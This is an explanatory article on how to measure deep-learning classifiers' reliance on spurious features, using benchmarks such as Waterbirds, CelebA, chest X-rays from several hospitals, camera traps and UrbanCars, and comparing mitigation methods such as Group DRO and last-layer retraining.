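# Measuring robustness to dataset bias in deep learning

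## Why a high test score can hide reliance on the wrong feature

Dataset bias is a pattern in a dataset that links a feature to the label, although the link is not part of the task. A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, a sentence or an X-ray, one of a fixed set of labels. In deep learning, the classifier is a neural network, and training adjusts its numerical parameters until its outputs match the labels on a collection of examples. Any feature that predicts the label in those examples can help the network match it. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives two cases from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Most of the "butterfly" images also show flowers, and most images of the tench, a freshwater fish, show a fisherman holding the catch, so a network can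 label many tench images correctly by responding to the fisherman.

The fisherman is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The fish is the intended feature, the one people meant the classifier to use. A decision rule that uses a spurious feature in place of the intended one is a shortcut. Researchers have studied this problem under several names. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list shortcut learning, simplicity bias, distributionally robust optimisation and the Clever Hans effect (named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by picking up unrelated signals), and they complain that each community mostly cites its own work. The practical question they share is whether a classifier stays accurate when the link between the spurious feature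 and the label weakens or disappears, and how to find out.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Much of the evidence comes from two image datasets. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the first, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They cut the birds out of photographs from a collection that supplies an outline of every bird, then pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The bird is the intended feature and the background is the spurious one. Because the researchers chose the pairings, they knew exactly how strong the link between bird type and background was.

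The second is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The classifier has to decide whether a person's hair is blond, and gender is the spurious feature. Few of the men in the photographs are blond, a correlation that nobody introduced on purpose.

In both datasets, the label and the spurious feature each have two values, which gives four groups. Each group contains all the examples with the same label and the same value of the spurious feature, such as waterbirds on land. In the majority groups, the spurious feature appears with its usual label, and in the minority groups it does not. Group labels are annotations that identify each example's group. *ExMap* (2024) gives the count for each group.

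| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 |
| CelebA | non-blond women | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | non-blond men | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | blond women | 22,880 | 2,480 |
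| CelebA | blond men | 1,387 | 180 |

### A classifier that reads only the background

A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" when the background is water and "landbird" otherwise gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds right, or 95.0%, and the other 240 wrong. If the four combinations of bird and background count equally, its accuracy is 50%, the average of 100, 100, 0 and 0. The same rule can therefore score anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the proportion of test images from each group.

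The overall accuracy of any classifier is a weighted sum,

accuracy = Σ α_g · a_g,

where a_g is the accuracy on group g and α_g is that group's share of the test images. With the training proportions of Waterbirds the weights are about 0.73 and 0.22 for the two majority groups, 0.04 for landbirds on water and 0.01 for waterbirds on land. A classifier that misses every single waterbird on land gives up 1.2 percentage points.

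Suppose the background rule is tested in the ordinary way, on a random fifth of the images set aside before training. Of these 959 images, about 911 belong to the majority groups, so the rule again scores about 95%. A classifier that does look at the bird, and errs on one image in twenty regardless of background, also scores about 95%. This test can't distinguish the two, and a larger test set drawn the same way would only estimate their shared accuracy more precisely. Held-out data are meant to catch memorisation, since a network that has only stored its training images will fail on new ones. The background rule doesn't rely on memorisation, so it works just as well on new images from the same source, where waterbirds still usually appear on water.

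Someone who already suspects the background and has group labels can score the minority images in a random split separately. But only about 11 of the 959 images would be waterbirds on land, so a single image would change the accuracy on that group by nine points. Sagawa and colleagues therefore gave each kind of bird equal numbers of land and water backgrounds in the test set and the validation set (held-out examples used to choose settings before the final test). They could do this only because they were making the images. CelebA comes with a fixed split and 180 blond men in the test set, so an accuracy of around 40% on that group has a margin of error of roughly seven points either way. If the label and the background always match in the source data, a random split contains no minority images to score. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no minority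 images, then tested it on all four groups. Its accuracy on the worst group was 38.4%, a failure that no split of its training data could have revealed.

Real networks do not rely on the background alone, but their scores can hide nearly as much. Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error over all training examples. Every image has the same weight in that average, so 56 waterbirds on land have little effect on it. Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train the same kind of network on Waterbirds with three different settings. They reported average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, and worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

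| Setting for standard training on Waterbirds | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Default, trained until it fits the data | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Training stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |

The three classifiers look similar in the first column, where their averages are within 3.5 points of one another, but their worst-group figures span more than 53 points. Training accuracy would not have revealed the problem either, since the network in the first row classified essentially every training image correctly, including those from minority groups, and still misclassified two in five new images from its worst group. On CelebA, the default setting gave 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports similar results for its own standard-trained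 networks. On Waterbirds, they scored 98.1% with the groups in their training proportions, 88.1% with the groups weighted equally and 70.7% on the worst group. The corresponding figures on CelebA were 95.3%, 81.2% and 44.9%.

The shortcut in CelebA works differently from the one in Waterbirds. A rule that labelled every woman blond and every man not blond would be right on only 55% of the training images, because most of the women are not blond. Labelling everyone "not blond" would be right on 85%. A classifier that recognises blond hair perfectly in women but never reports it in men would be right on 99.1%. It has learned the intended feature but ignores it in men, which causes few errors because very few of the training images show blond men.

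A low worst-group score is good evidence that a model relies on the spurious feature, but weak evidence that it failed to learn the intended one. In Kirichenko and colleagues' Waterbirds experiments, a network with 73.8% worst-group accuracy after standard training scored 93.7% on the same kind of birds against a plain grey background. A network trained without any minority images scored 94% on this test, compared with 95.5% for a network trained only on grey backgrounds. Both networks had therefore learned information about the birds, but their output also depended too heavily on the background.

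### Chest X-rays and the hospitals they came from

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset with an artificial flaw. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found the same kind of flaw in medical data, where nobody had deliberately introduced it. They collected 158,323 chest radiographs from three American hospital systems and trained networks to detect pneumonia. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from the Indiana network.

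The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A pneumonia-detection network trained and tested on pooled images from Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.931. A rule that ignored the image and ranked each case only by how common pneumonia was at its hospital still reached 0.861 on the same test images. This worked because about 91% of the pneumonia images in the pooled data came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from NIH.

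When all the test data come from one hospital, the network can't use differences between hospitals to raise its score. Tested this way, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It scored 0.815 at Indiana, which contributed no training data.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for over 99.9% of the test images from both Mount Sinai and NIH. One cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field to mark left and right, but the network did not need it. In a sample of 100 NIH images, nearly three quarters of the regions in an average image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

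This evidence is circumstantial, since a network that can detect the hospital may not use it. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that varied how informative the hospital was. Each cohort had 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and 5% pneumonia overall, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed. With 5% pneumonia at each hospital, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled test data and 0.732 at Indiana. With a more biased split of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the ordinary test score, the pooled AUC, rose to 0.899 even though the classifier got worse, with its AUC at Indiana falling to 0.641.

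All these figures come from held-out images, and for Mount Sinai and NIH the researchers kept each patient's images on the same side of the split. They followed good practice, but this didn't reveal the problem because the training, tuning and test images all came from the same two hospitals.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so its confidence intervals are wide (0.745 to 0.885 for the pooled network). The hospitals also differed in their patients and in how liberally cases were labelled as pneumonia. Pooling did not obviously hurt performance at Indiana, where the pooled network did at least as well as the networks trained on a single hospital, which scored 0.725 and 0.756. But the pooled network's test score of 0.931 greatly overestimated how well it would perform at a new hospital.

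The result comes from a 2018 network that used small, downsampled images, so it doesn't show how often the radiology systems now in use rely on signs of which hospital an image came from. But the problem with the test persists. Delzer and Bender (2026), who cite the case, observe that validation and test splits often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data and so overestimate how well a model generalises. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes a dataset that deliberately recreates the problem, with 90% of its pneumonia patients from one hospital's collection and 90% of its healthy patients from another's.

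### Training methods meant to reduce the reliance

A mitigation method is a training procedure meant to reduce reliance on spurious features. Five such methods appear often in comparisons, and they differ most in what information about the groups they require.

- Reweighting multiplies each example's error by a factor that grows as its group gets smaller. With weights of one over the group size, a waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. (Some benchmarks, Yang and colleagues' among them, use the word for weighting by label alone, which leaves the background out of account.)
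- Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, is the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds. It minimises the average error of whichever group currently has the highest, in place of the average over everybody.
- Learning from Failure (LfF), from *Learning from Failure* (2020), trains two networks side by side, one of them deliberately biased towards whatever is easy, and gives more weight in the second to the examples that the first struggles with.
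- Just Train Twice (JTT) comes from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*. It trains a network briefly in the standard way, collects the training examples that this network gets wrong, and trains a second network in which those examples count several times over.
- Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting (DFR), keeps a standard-trained network as it is and refits only its final layer on a small set in which the groups are equally common.

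Group DRO and reweighting by group need a group label for every training example. DFR needs group labels only for its small balanced set. LfF and JTT train without group labels, on the assumption that the examples a briefly trained or biased network fails on will mostly be the minority ones. JTT still relies on some group labels, because Liu and colleagues used a labelled validation set to choose its settings and found those labels essential.

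### Adversarial robustness and fairness are different questions

The best-known other use of "robust" in machine learning concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a particular model gets them wrong. The alteration is usually found by searching for small pixel changes that flip the model's answer. A picture of a waterbird in a forest is clear but of a kind that was rare in training, and it involves no attacker or search. A network could withstand small pixel changes and still rely on the background, or ignore the background and still be vulnerable to an attack, so a score on one kind of test is weak evidence about the other.

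Demographic fairness is closer to robustness, and the two overlap in CelebA because the spurious feature there is gender. Their aims can still differ. Liu and colleagues point out that fairness research on worst-group performance explicitly tries to equalise the loss across groups. By that standard, a classifier with 60% accuracy on all four groups would pass and one with accuracies of 99, 97, 92 and 85% would fail, even though the second is more accurate on every group. Another version of fairness aims only to make the worst-off group do as well as possible, and Yang and colleagues note that the fairness and robustness objectives then become identical when demographic attributes define the groups. In Waterbirds, however, no one is owed equal treatment, and the groups matter only because they show what the classifier is using.

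### What a good score on a shifted test set supports

An in-distribution test set has the same make-up as the training data, so a model can score well on it while relying on a spurious feature. A shifted test set, which changes the link between that feature and the label, can reveal the problem. Mitigation methods can do very well on such tests. With early stopping, Sagawa and colleagues' Group DRO network got 86.0% accuracy on its worst group in Waterbirds, compared with 6.7% for standard training.

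A model that gets at least 86% on each of the four groups also gets at least 86% on any test set that mixes them, whatever the proportions, because a weighted average cannot be lower than the lowest value in it. Group DRO is designed for such changes in the mixture. But this reasoning applies only if the images within each group stay as they were, with the same bird species in the same proportions and the same few kinds of scenery behind them.

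*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests that assumption by changing the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds. Most of the methods it compares lost worst-group accuracy. The performance of PDE, which had been slightly ahead of the paper's own method on the original dataset, fell by about 34.7%. The paper's method was built for this kind of change, so the test suits it. Still, a moderate change in the birds changed the ranking even though the spurious feature was still the background.

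A good result on one spurious feature may not carry over to others. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, compared Group DRO with standard training on several datasets, weighting all groups equally. On CelebA, in a single run, Group DRO scored 88.5% and standard training 80.3%. On a set of handwritten digits with several spurious features at once, Group DRO scored 27.2% and standard training 42.0%. Some evidence also suggests that reducing a model's reliance on one spurious feature can increase its reliance on another. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of their own benchmark, which considers one attribute at a time.

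A high worst-group score on Waterbirds is good evidence that a model trained on those images no longer depends much on whether the bird and the scenery match. Anyone who calls the method that produced the score "robust to dataset bias" is also predicting how it will behave on biases the test didn't include, and that prediction needs separate evidence.

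## Deciding which bias to test

Before building a test, an evaluator has to specify the intended feature, the spurious feature, and how the link between the spurious feature and the label will change after deployment. For Waterbirds, the evaluator expects each kind of bird to appear equally often on land and on water.

Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers for *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* and found that researchers rarely specify which distributions a model should generalise to. No classifier can generalise to all of them, because for any correlation, someone can construct data in which it fails. Requiring robustness to every possible change would therefore make every feature spurious, including the bird.

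Researchers also disagree about what makes a correlation spurious. In Bell and Wang's count, 44% of the papers used the term for correlations that don't carry over to new data, 36% for correlations that are irrelevant to the task, 28% for harmful ones and 18% for ones a human wouldn't use (some papers used several criteria). Only 4% relied on a causal definition like the one in statistics, where a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. These criteria can conflict. For example, bright nights coincide with large tides because the phase of the moon affects both. That correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable enough to help forecast the tide.

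### When the background is legitimate evidence

The same background can be useful evidence in one deployment and misleading in another. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a network to identify animals in images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by motion or heat, at ten sites in the American Southwest. The network misclassified 19.06% of images taken on other days at the same sites and 41.04% of images from nine new sites in the same region.

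Each site has its own mix of species, so a network can use the rocks and bushes in a picture to help predict which animal is in it. This works as long as biologists leave the cameras where they are, but the background becomes a spurious feature if they move the cameras.

The sites also differ in lighting, camera type and viewing angle, so the jump in error doesn't measure reliance on the background alone. When Beery and colleagues used images cropped to the animal, both errors fell by more than half, to 8.14% at the old sites and 19.56% at the new ones. The error at the new sites was still more than twice as high as at the old ones.

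The background can change even when the camera doesn't move. Beery and colleagues found that splitting training and test images at a single date made the task harder, because vegetation and species changed with the seasons, so they alternated training days with test days. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that ecologists care most about this kind of change, since they want reliable results over time from the cameras they already have. Its benchmark splits the pictures from each of 546 cameras into periods of 30 days or more, and tests a model on the period after the ones it trained on.

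For the 20 cameras that Jeon and colleagues list individually, a network already trained on biological images averaged 75.8% with no further training. Ordinary fine-tuning on each site's earlier pictures lowered this to 53.2%, while fine-tuning that also corrected for rare species raised it to 82.2%. They blame scarce and uneven data as well as changes in background and species, so background isn't the only cause here either. Still, good results on alternating days are a poor guide to performance the next winter, even if the camera stays unchanged.

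### Four types of shift

A spurious correlation is only one of the ways in which training data can differ from the data a model meets later. Yang and colleagues distinguish four. They describe an input x as a set of core features, x_core, which determine the label, plus attributes a, such as the background, the hospital or a person's gender. Bayes' rule then splits the probability of label y into three factors:

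P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] · [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] · P(y)

The left factor compares how common the core features are under label y with how common they are overall. Yang and colleagues assume this factor stays the same between training and testing, which excludes changes in the birds themselves, such as a new mix of species. The middle factor is the attribute's contribution, and P(y) is how common the label is.

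Suppose a bird in Waterbirds is so blurred that its shape gives no information. Waterbirds make up 23.2% of the training images. About 95% of waterbirds have a water background, compared with 25.9% of all birds, so the middle factor for "waterbird" on water is 3.67, which raises the probability to 85%. On land, the probability drops to 1.6%. If the bird is clear enough to determine the label, the middle factor is 1 and the background doesn't change the probability. An ideal predictor would use the training data this way, but real networks also use the background when the bird is perfectly visible, as the results on plain grey backgrounds showed.

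The four types of shift are:

- Spurious correlation, where an attribute goes with a label in the training data but not in the test data.
- Attribute imbalance, where some attribute values are much rarer than others in training but not in testing. This would happen if 95% of both waterbirds and landbirds were on land.
- Class imbalance, where some labels are much rarer than others in training but not in testing.
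- Attribute generalisation, where the test data contain attribute values that the training data lacked, such as birds in the snow.

Spurious correlation distorts the middle factor, and class imbalance distorts P(y). Yang and colleagues also trace attribute imbalance to the middle factor, but this is less convincing. If water is equally rare behind both kinds of bird, the middle factor is 1 on any background, so an ideal predictor would ignore the background. More likely, the network is trained on too few water scenes to learn what birds look like in them. If an attribute value never appears in training, the middle factor is zero divided by zero, so the training data can't determine it.

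Real datasets usually combine several types of bias. Waterbirds has a spurious correlation, but Yang and colleagues also list it under class imbalance and attribute imbalance, because 77% of its training images show landbirds and 74% have land backgrounds. A method could raise its score on Waterbirds by correcting any of the three.

### Which types the methods help with

Yang and colleagues compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of photographs, text and medical records, training more than 10,000 models. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random hyperparameter settings, chose the best one on validation data and repeated it with three random seeds. In their main comparison, the algorithms had no group labels, so methods that normally use groups, including Group DRO, used classes instead. Three of the 20 algorithms can't run without group labels, leaving standard training and 16 alternatives.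 The table gives worst-group accuracy on eight of the datasets, and the last column gives the number of alternatives with a higher mean than standard training.

| Dataset and task | Types of shift | Standard training | Best alternative | Alternatives that did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | spurious correlation, attribute and class imbalance | 69.1% | 89.0% | 16 of 16 |
| CelebA | spurious correlation, class imbalance | 57.6% | 74.1% | 12 of 16 |
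| MetaShift: cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | spurious correlation | 82.1% | 85.1% | 10 of 16 |
| MIMICNotes: predicting death from clinical notes | class imbalance | 80.4% | 84.0% | 13 of 16 |
| MultiNLI: whether one sentence follows from another | attribute imbalance | 66.4% | 66.8% | 3 of 16 |
| MIMIC-CXR: whether a chest X-ray is normal | attribute imbalance | 68.6% | 68.7% | 1 of 16 |
| ImageNetBG: objects on swapped backgrounds | unseen attributes | 76.8% | 78.2% | 6 of 16 |
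| Living17: living things from new subclasses | unseen attributes | 27.7% | 33.1% | 8 of 16 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that current methods give consistent gains for spurious correlation and class imbalance, little gain for attribute imbalance, and none for unseen attributes. The results in the table mostly support this, although the best gain on Living17 is larger than the best gain on MetaShift. However, picking the best of 16 results after seeing them tends to overstate the gain, and half the alternatives did no better than standard training on Living17. On NICO++, which tests models on photographs with combinations of object and setting that are missing from training, only two of the 16 beat standard training.

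Another of their experiments suggests why the types differ. They balanced the training data either for the final layer alone or for the rest of the network, which computes the features that the final layer uses. Balancing the final layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points for spurious correlation and 11.9 for class imbalance, but by 0.0 for attribute imbalance. Balancing the rest of the network raised it by 1.1 points for attribute imbalance and lowered it slightly for the other types. For unseen attributes, both approaches lowered it by 0.4 points. Standard training seems to produce good features under spurious correlation and class imbalance, though the final layer weighs them badly, while under attribute imbalance the features themselves need to be improved.

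Researchers who claim that a model is robust to bias should therefore say which type of bias they mean. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA are evidence about spurious correlation, and perhaps class imbalance, but not about how well a pneumonia detector will perform on images from a scanner that was absent from its training data.

### Measuring the strength of a bias

Two datasets with the same type of shift can have it to very different degrees. For spurious correlations, Yang and colleagues measure this with normalised mutual information (NMI) between the attribute A and the label Y:

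NMI = 2 · I(A; Y) / (H(A) + H(Y))

H is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable, measured here in bits. I(A; Y) is mutual information, which is how much knowing the label reduces the uncertainty about the attribute. NMI is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

In the Waterbirds training set, 1,113 of the 4,795 birds are waterbirds, so H(Y) is 0.782 bits. The background is water in 1,241 images, so H(A) is 0.825 bits. Guessing the background from the label is correct about 95% of the time, which leaves 0.287 bits of uncertainty about the background. The mutual information is 0.825 − 0.287 = 0.538 bits, and the NMI is 2 × 0.538 / (0.825 + 0.782) = 0.67.

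CelebA has an NMI of only 0.11, yet standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 57.6% on it, compared with 69.1% on Waterbirds. One likely reason is that mutual information is an average over all the training images, so the few blond men hardly affect it, even though they alone can determine the worst-group accuracy.

NMI also doesn't depend on what the images look like. Suppose one photographer had taken 95% of the waterbird pictures and another had taken 95% of the landbird pictures. The NMI between photographer and label would be about as high as it is for the background, but if the two photographers' pictures looked alike, no network could use the correlation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, though they expect most of the attributes in their datasets to be easy to recognise. In the pneumonia study, a separate network could easily recognise the hospital from the image.

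Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, include this missing ingredient in a simplified mathematical model. It has one intended and one spurious feature, each with a separability m, which measures how far apart the feature's two values lie relative to the spread around them. If the classifier has no built-in preference for either label, its accuracy on a group is

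accuracy = Φ((m₁ ± τ · m₂) / √(m₁ + τ² · m₂))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, m₁ belongs to the intended feature and m₂ to the spurious one. The weight that the classifier puts on the spurious feature, relative to the intended one, is τ, and it depends on the mix of groups in training. The sign is plus for majority groups and minus for minority groups. With m₁ = m₂ = 2 and τ = 0, accuracy is 92.1% on every group. With τ = 0.5, it is 97.1% on the majority groups and 73.6% on the minority groups. If m₂ is zero, the gap disappears however strong the correlation is.

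The model assumes bell-shaped features and a linear classifier, so it is better for understanding the effect than for predicting a particular network's score. Still, its results suggest that group proportions only loosely predict how much the bias lowers accuracy. With both separabilities at 2, a perfectly balanced training set gives a group-balanced accuracy of 92.1%, and a tenth of the mixes that Pan and colleagues computed reach at least 91.8%.

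Other measures have similar problems. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines the bias level as the largest value of P(a | y) / P(a) over all pairs of attribute value and label. In the Waterbirds dataset, the largest value is 3.67, for waterbirds on water. Randomly discarding landbirds until the two kinds of bird were equally common would lower the bias level to about 1.9, even though 95% of each kind would still appear on its matching background.

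A lower bias level doesn't reliably produce a more robust classifier either. Dharmasiri and colleagues trained networks on the 40% of each dataset that was hardest for an earlier network. This subset had a lower bias level than a random 40%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 58.2% to 74.6% on Waterbirds, but fell from 77.4% to 63.0% on CivilComments, a set of online comments to be classified as toxic or non-toxic.

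### Choosing which examples are out of context

The images that break the usual pattern in Waterbirds are obvious, but ordinary photographs contain many objects, so the evaluator needs a rule for what counts as out of context. Madras and Zemel (2021), in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, describe a general procedure. The evaluator writes a yes-or-no rule based on extra information about each example, such as its background or date, and tests only on the examples for which the answer is yes.

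They applied two such rules to COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labeled and outlined objects and surfaces. The task was to predict whether a photograph contained a particular object, such as a cow.

The co-occurrence rule uses things that often appear with the object and take up more of the image, such as grass for a cow or a road for a car. An image of a cow with none of these things is out of context, and so is an image of a field of grass without a cow. The gist rule uses the captions people wrote for each photograph. It converts them to numerical vectors and compares their average with the average for training images that contain the object. An image is out of context if it contains a cow but its captions are unlike those of typical cow pictures, or if it has no cow but its captions are similar to those.

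The co-occurrence and gist rules can give different results for the same image. Cows on pavement are out of context under the co-occurrence rule because there is no grass, but in context under the gist rule because the picture is mainly about cows. If a picture shows a giraffe with a few cows on the grass behind it, the cows are in context under the co-occurrence rule, but out of context under the gist rule because the picture is mainly about the giraffe.

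Madras and Zemel compared several training methods on 12 COCO objects under both rules, and on Waterbirds. They set the gist threshold so that both rules picked the same number of images. The table shows the AUC on out-of-context images, with the COCO results averaged over the 12 objects.

| Method | Waterbirds | COCO, co-occurrence rule | COCO, gist rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.691 | 0.865 | 0.826 |
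| Reweighting by group | 0.744 | 0.905 | 0.849 |
| Group DRO | 0.929 | 0.911 | 0.849 |

On Waterbirds, Group DRO does far better than standard training and simple reweighting. On COCO, its advantage over standard training shrinks from 0.238 to 0.046 under the co-occurrence rule and 0.023 under the gist rule, and simple reweighting does about as well. Waterbirds and COCO differ in many ways, so the drop can't be attributed to the rule alone. The two COCO columns are easier to compare because they use the same photographs and objects. For fire hydrants, Group DRO beat standard training by 0.946 to 0.913 under the co-occurrence rule but lost by 0.823 to 0.840 under the gist rule. The same reversal occurred for surfboards.

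Madras and Zemel argue that the methods benefit when their group labels match the rule behind the test. In Waterbirds, Group DRO trains on the same groups that the test uses. In COCO, they defined each object's groups by whether the other object most strongly associated with it was present. This is close to the co-occurrence rule but captures only part of what makes a whole scene unusual. They also picked the 12 objects for which the co-occurrence rule identified especially difficult images, so the gains for a typical object may be different.

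## Building test sets with several known biases

The Waterbirds test varies only the background, the same feature that Group DRO's training labels describe. Most photographs contain many features that could predict the label, and a network that stops using one of them has to rely on something else, either the intended feature or another spurious one. A benchmark that varies a single spurious feature can't distinguish these cases, because any other spurious feature keeps its usual link to the label in the test images and still produces correct answers.

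To tell the effects of several biases apart, an evaluator needs labels for each spurious feature and enough test images of each combination. Combinations that go against several spurious correlations at once are rare in collected data, so most researchers make the images themselves.

### Seven biases in one image

Shrestha and colleagues built Biased MNIST from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image is a 3 × 3 grid with a digit in one of the cells, and the task is to name the digit. A model can also guess the digit from seven other properties: the digit's colour, size and position in the grid, the background texture and its colour, and the letters that appear alongside the digit and their colour.

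A single number, p_bias, sets the strength of all seven correlations. Each digit has a preferred value of each property, and p_bias is the share of its images with that value. In training it is 0.7, so 70% of the 3s might have the same texture and 70% the same letters. In the test set it is 0.1, which is about what chance would give with ten digits, so none of the seven properties helps predict the digit.

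A network that used only one property would be right on 70% of the training images. If the seven properties vary independently, at least four of them point to the right digit in 87% of the training images, so a majority vote among them would be right at least that often without using the digit's shape. The same vote would do no better than guessing on the test set. Ignoring one property wouldn't help much, since at least four of the other six would still point to the right digit in 74% of the training images.

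Shrestha and colleagues compared standard training with seven mitigation methods on Biased MNIST, CelebA and GQA. In GQA, a visual question answering dataset, the network answers questions about photographs, such as what colour a cup is. Many questions have a usual answer, so a network can often be right without examining the photograph. The researchers tested on GQA-OOD, a version that separates questions with common answers from those with rare ones.

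| Dataset | Standard training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 80.3% | 88.5% |
| Biased MNIST | 42.0% | 27.2% |
| GQA | 44.8% | 26.4% |

Someone who had tested only on CelebA would have recommended Group DRO. On Biased MNIST, LfF beat both with 56.6%.

### Why more labels didn't help

The two low scores for Group DRO are averages over runs with different group labels. On GQA, Shrestha and colleagues grouped the questions in several ways. With only two groups, Group DRO scored 46.9%, slightly above standard training. The finest grouping had 133,328 groups, and methods that relied on group labels failed as the number grew. The low scores therefore reflect Group DRO's sensitivity to how the evaluator defines the groups more than a weakness at answering questions about photographs.

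At the finest grouping, even a million training questions would average fewer than eight per group. With so few examples, one odd question can determine which group gets the most weight in Group DRO.

On Biased MNIST, Shrestha and colleagues found that methods given labels for some biases still exploited the unlabelled ones. Labelling all seven biases gave little improvement. Reweighting by group then scored 44.0%, two points above standard training and 12.6 points below LfF. If each of the seven properties had ten values, combining them with the ten digits would give a hundred million groups, so most would be empty and most of the others would contain a single image.

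The methods appeared robust to one of the seven biases, the digit's position, because the network couldn't detect position. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, and if it then averages their responses, it loses most of the information about where each response came from. An evaluator should therefore check that a network given standard training exploits each planted bias before crediting a method with resisting it.

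Shrestha and colleagues ran each method only once on CelebA and GQA. A gap of 18 points on GQA is unlikely to be luck, but Group DRO's two-point lead with two groups could be. Their preference for methods that need no bias labels is based on only two such methods, LfF and spectral decoupling (which penalises large output values). The evidence that methods given bias labels fail is stronger, because the failure appears on two quite different datasets and has a plausible cause.

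### UrbanCars

Seven biases are hard to disentangle, so a simpler dataset with two makes it easier to see what happens when a method removes only one of them. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, by Li, Evtimov and colleagues, introduces such a dataset, UrbanCars. Each image has a car in the centre, a scene behind it and another object on the right. The task is to classify the car as "urban", such as a sedan or hatchback, or "country", such as a truck or van. The backgrounds are also urban (alleys, crosswalks) or country (forest and field roads), as are the objects (fire hydrants and stop signs, or cows and horses).

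In the training set, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time. Li and colleagues made the two correlations independent, so both match in 90.25% of the images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. In the validation and test sets, each matches half the time.

They first computed accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training data, then measured how far it fell on images with an unusual background, an unusual object, or both. A model trained the standard way scored 97.6% overall. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was unusual and by 11.2 points when only the object was. When both were unusual, it fell by 69.2 points, far more than the two separate drops combined.

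Two cues that agree can usually override the third. If a sedan is on a forest road next to a fire hydrant, the car and the hydrant both suggest "urban". If a cow replaces the hydrant, the car is the only urban cue left, and the network classified 28.4% of such images correctly. Guessing would get 50%, so the network was mostly following the background and the object rather than the car. Changing only the background would have revealed a moderate weakness but not this failure.

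Li and colleagues then gave several methods labels for the background, the object or both. Subsampling discards training images until all the labelled groups are the same size. In the table, a negative number means that accuracy rose.

| Method | Labels supplied | Overall accuracy | Drop, unusual background | Drop, unusual object | Drop, both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
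| Group DRO | background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Subsampling | background | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Subsampling | object | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Subsampling | both | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| DFR | background | 97.4% | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| DFR | object | 97.4% | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
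| DFR | both | 89.7% | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

In "A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma", Li and colleagues found that when each method was given labels for only one spurious feature, the resulting models relied less on that feature and more on the other. The increase in reliance on the other feature was large for Group DRO and subsampling but small for DFR with background labels.

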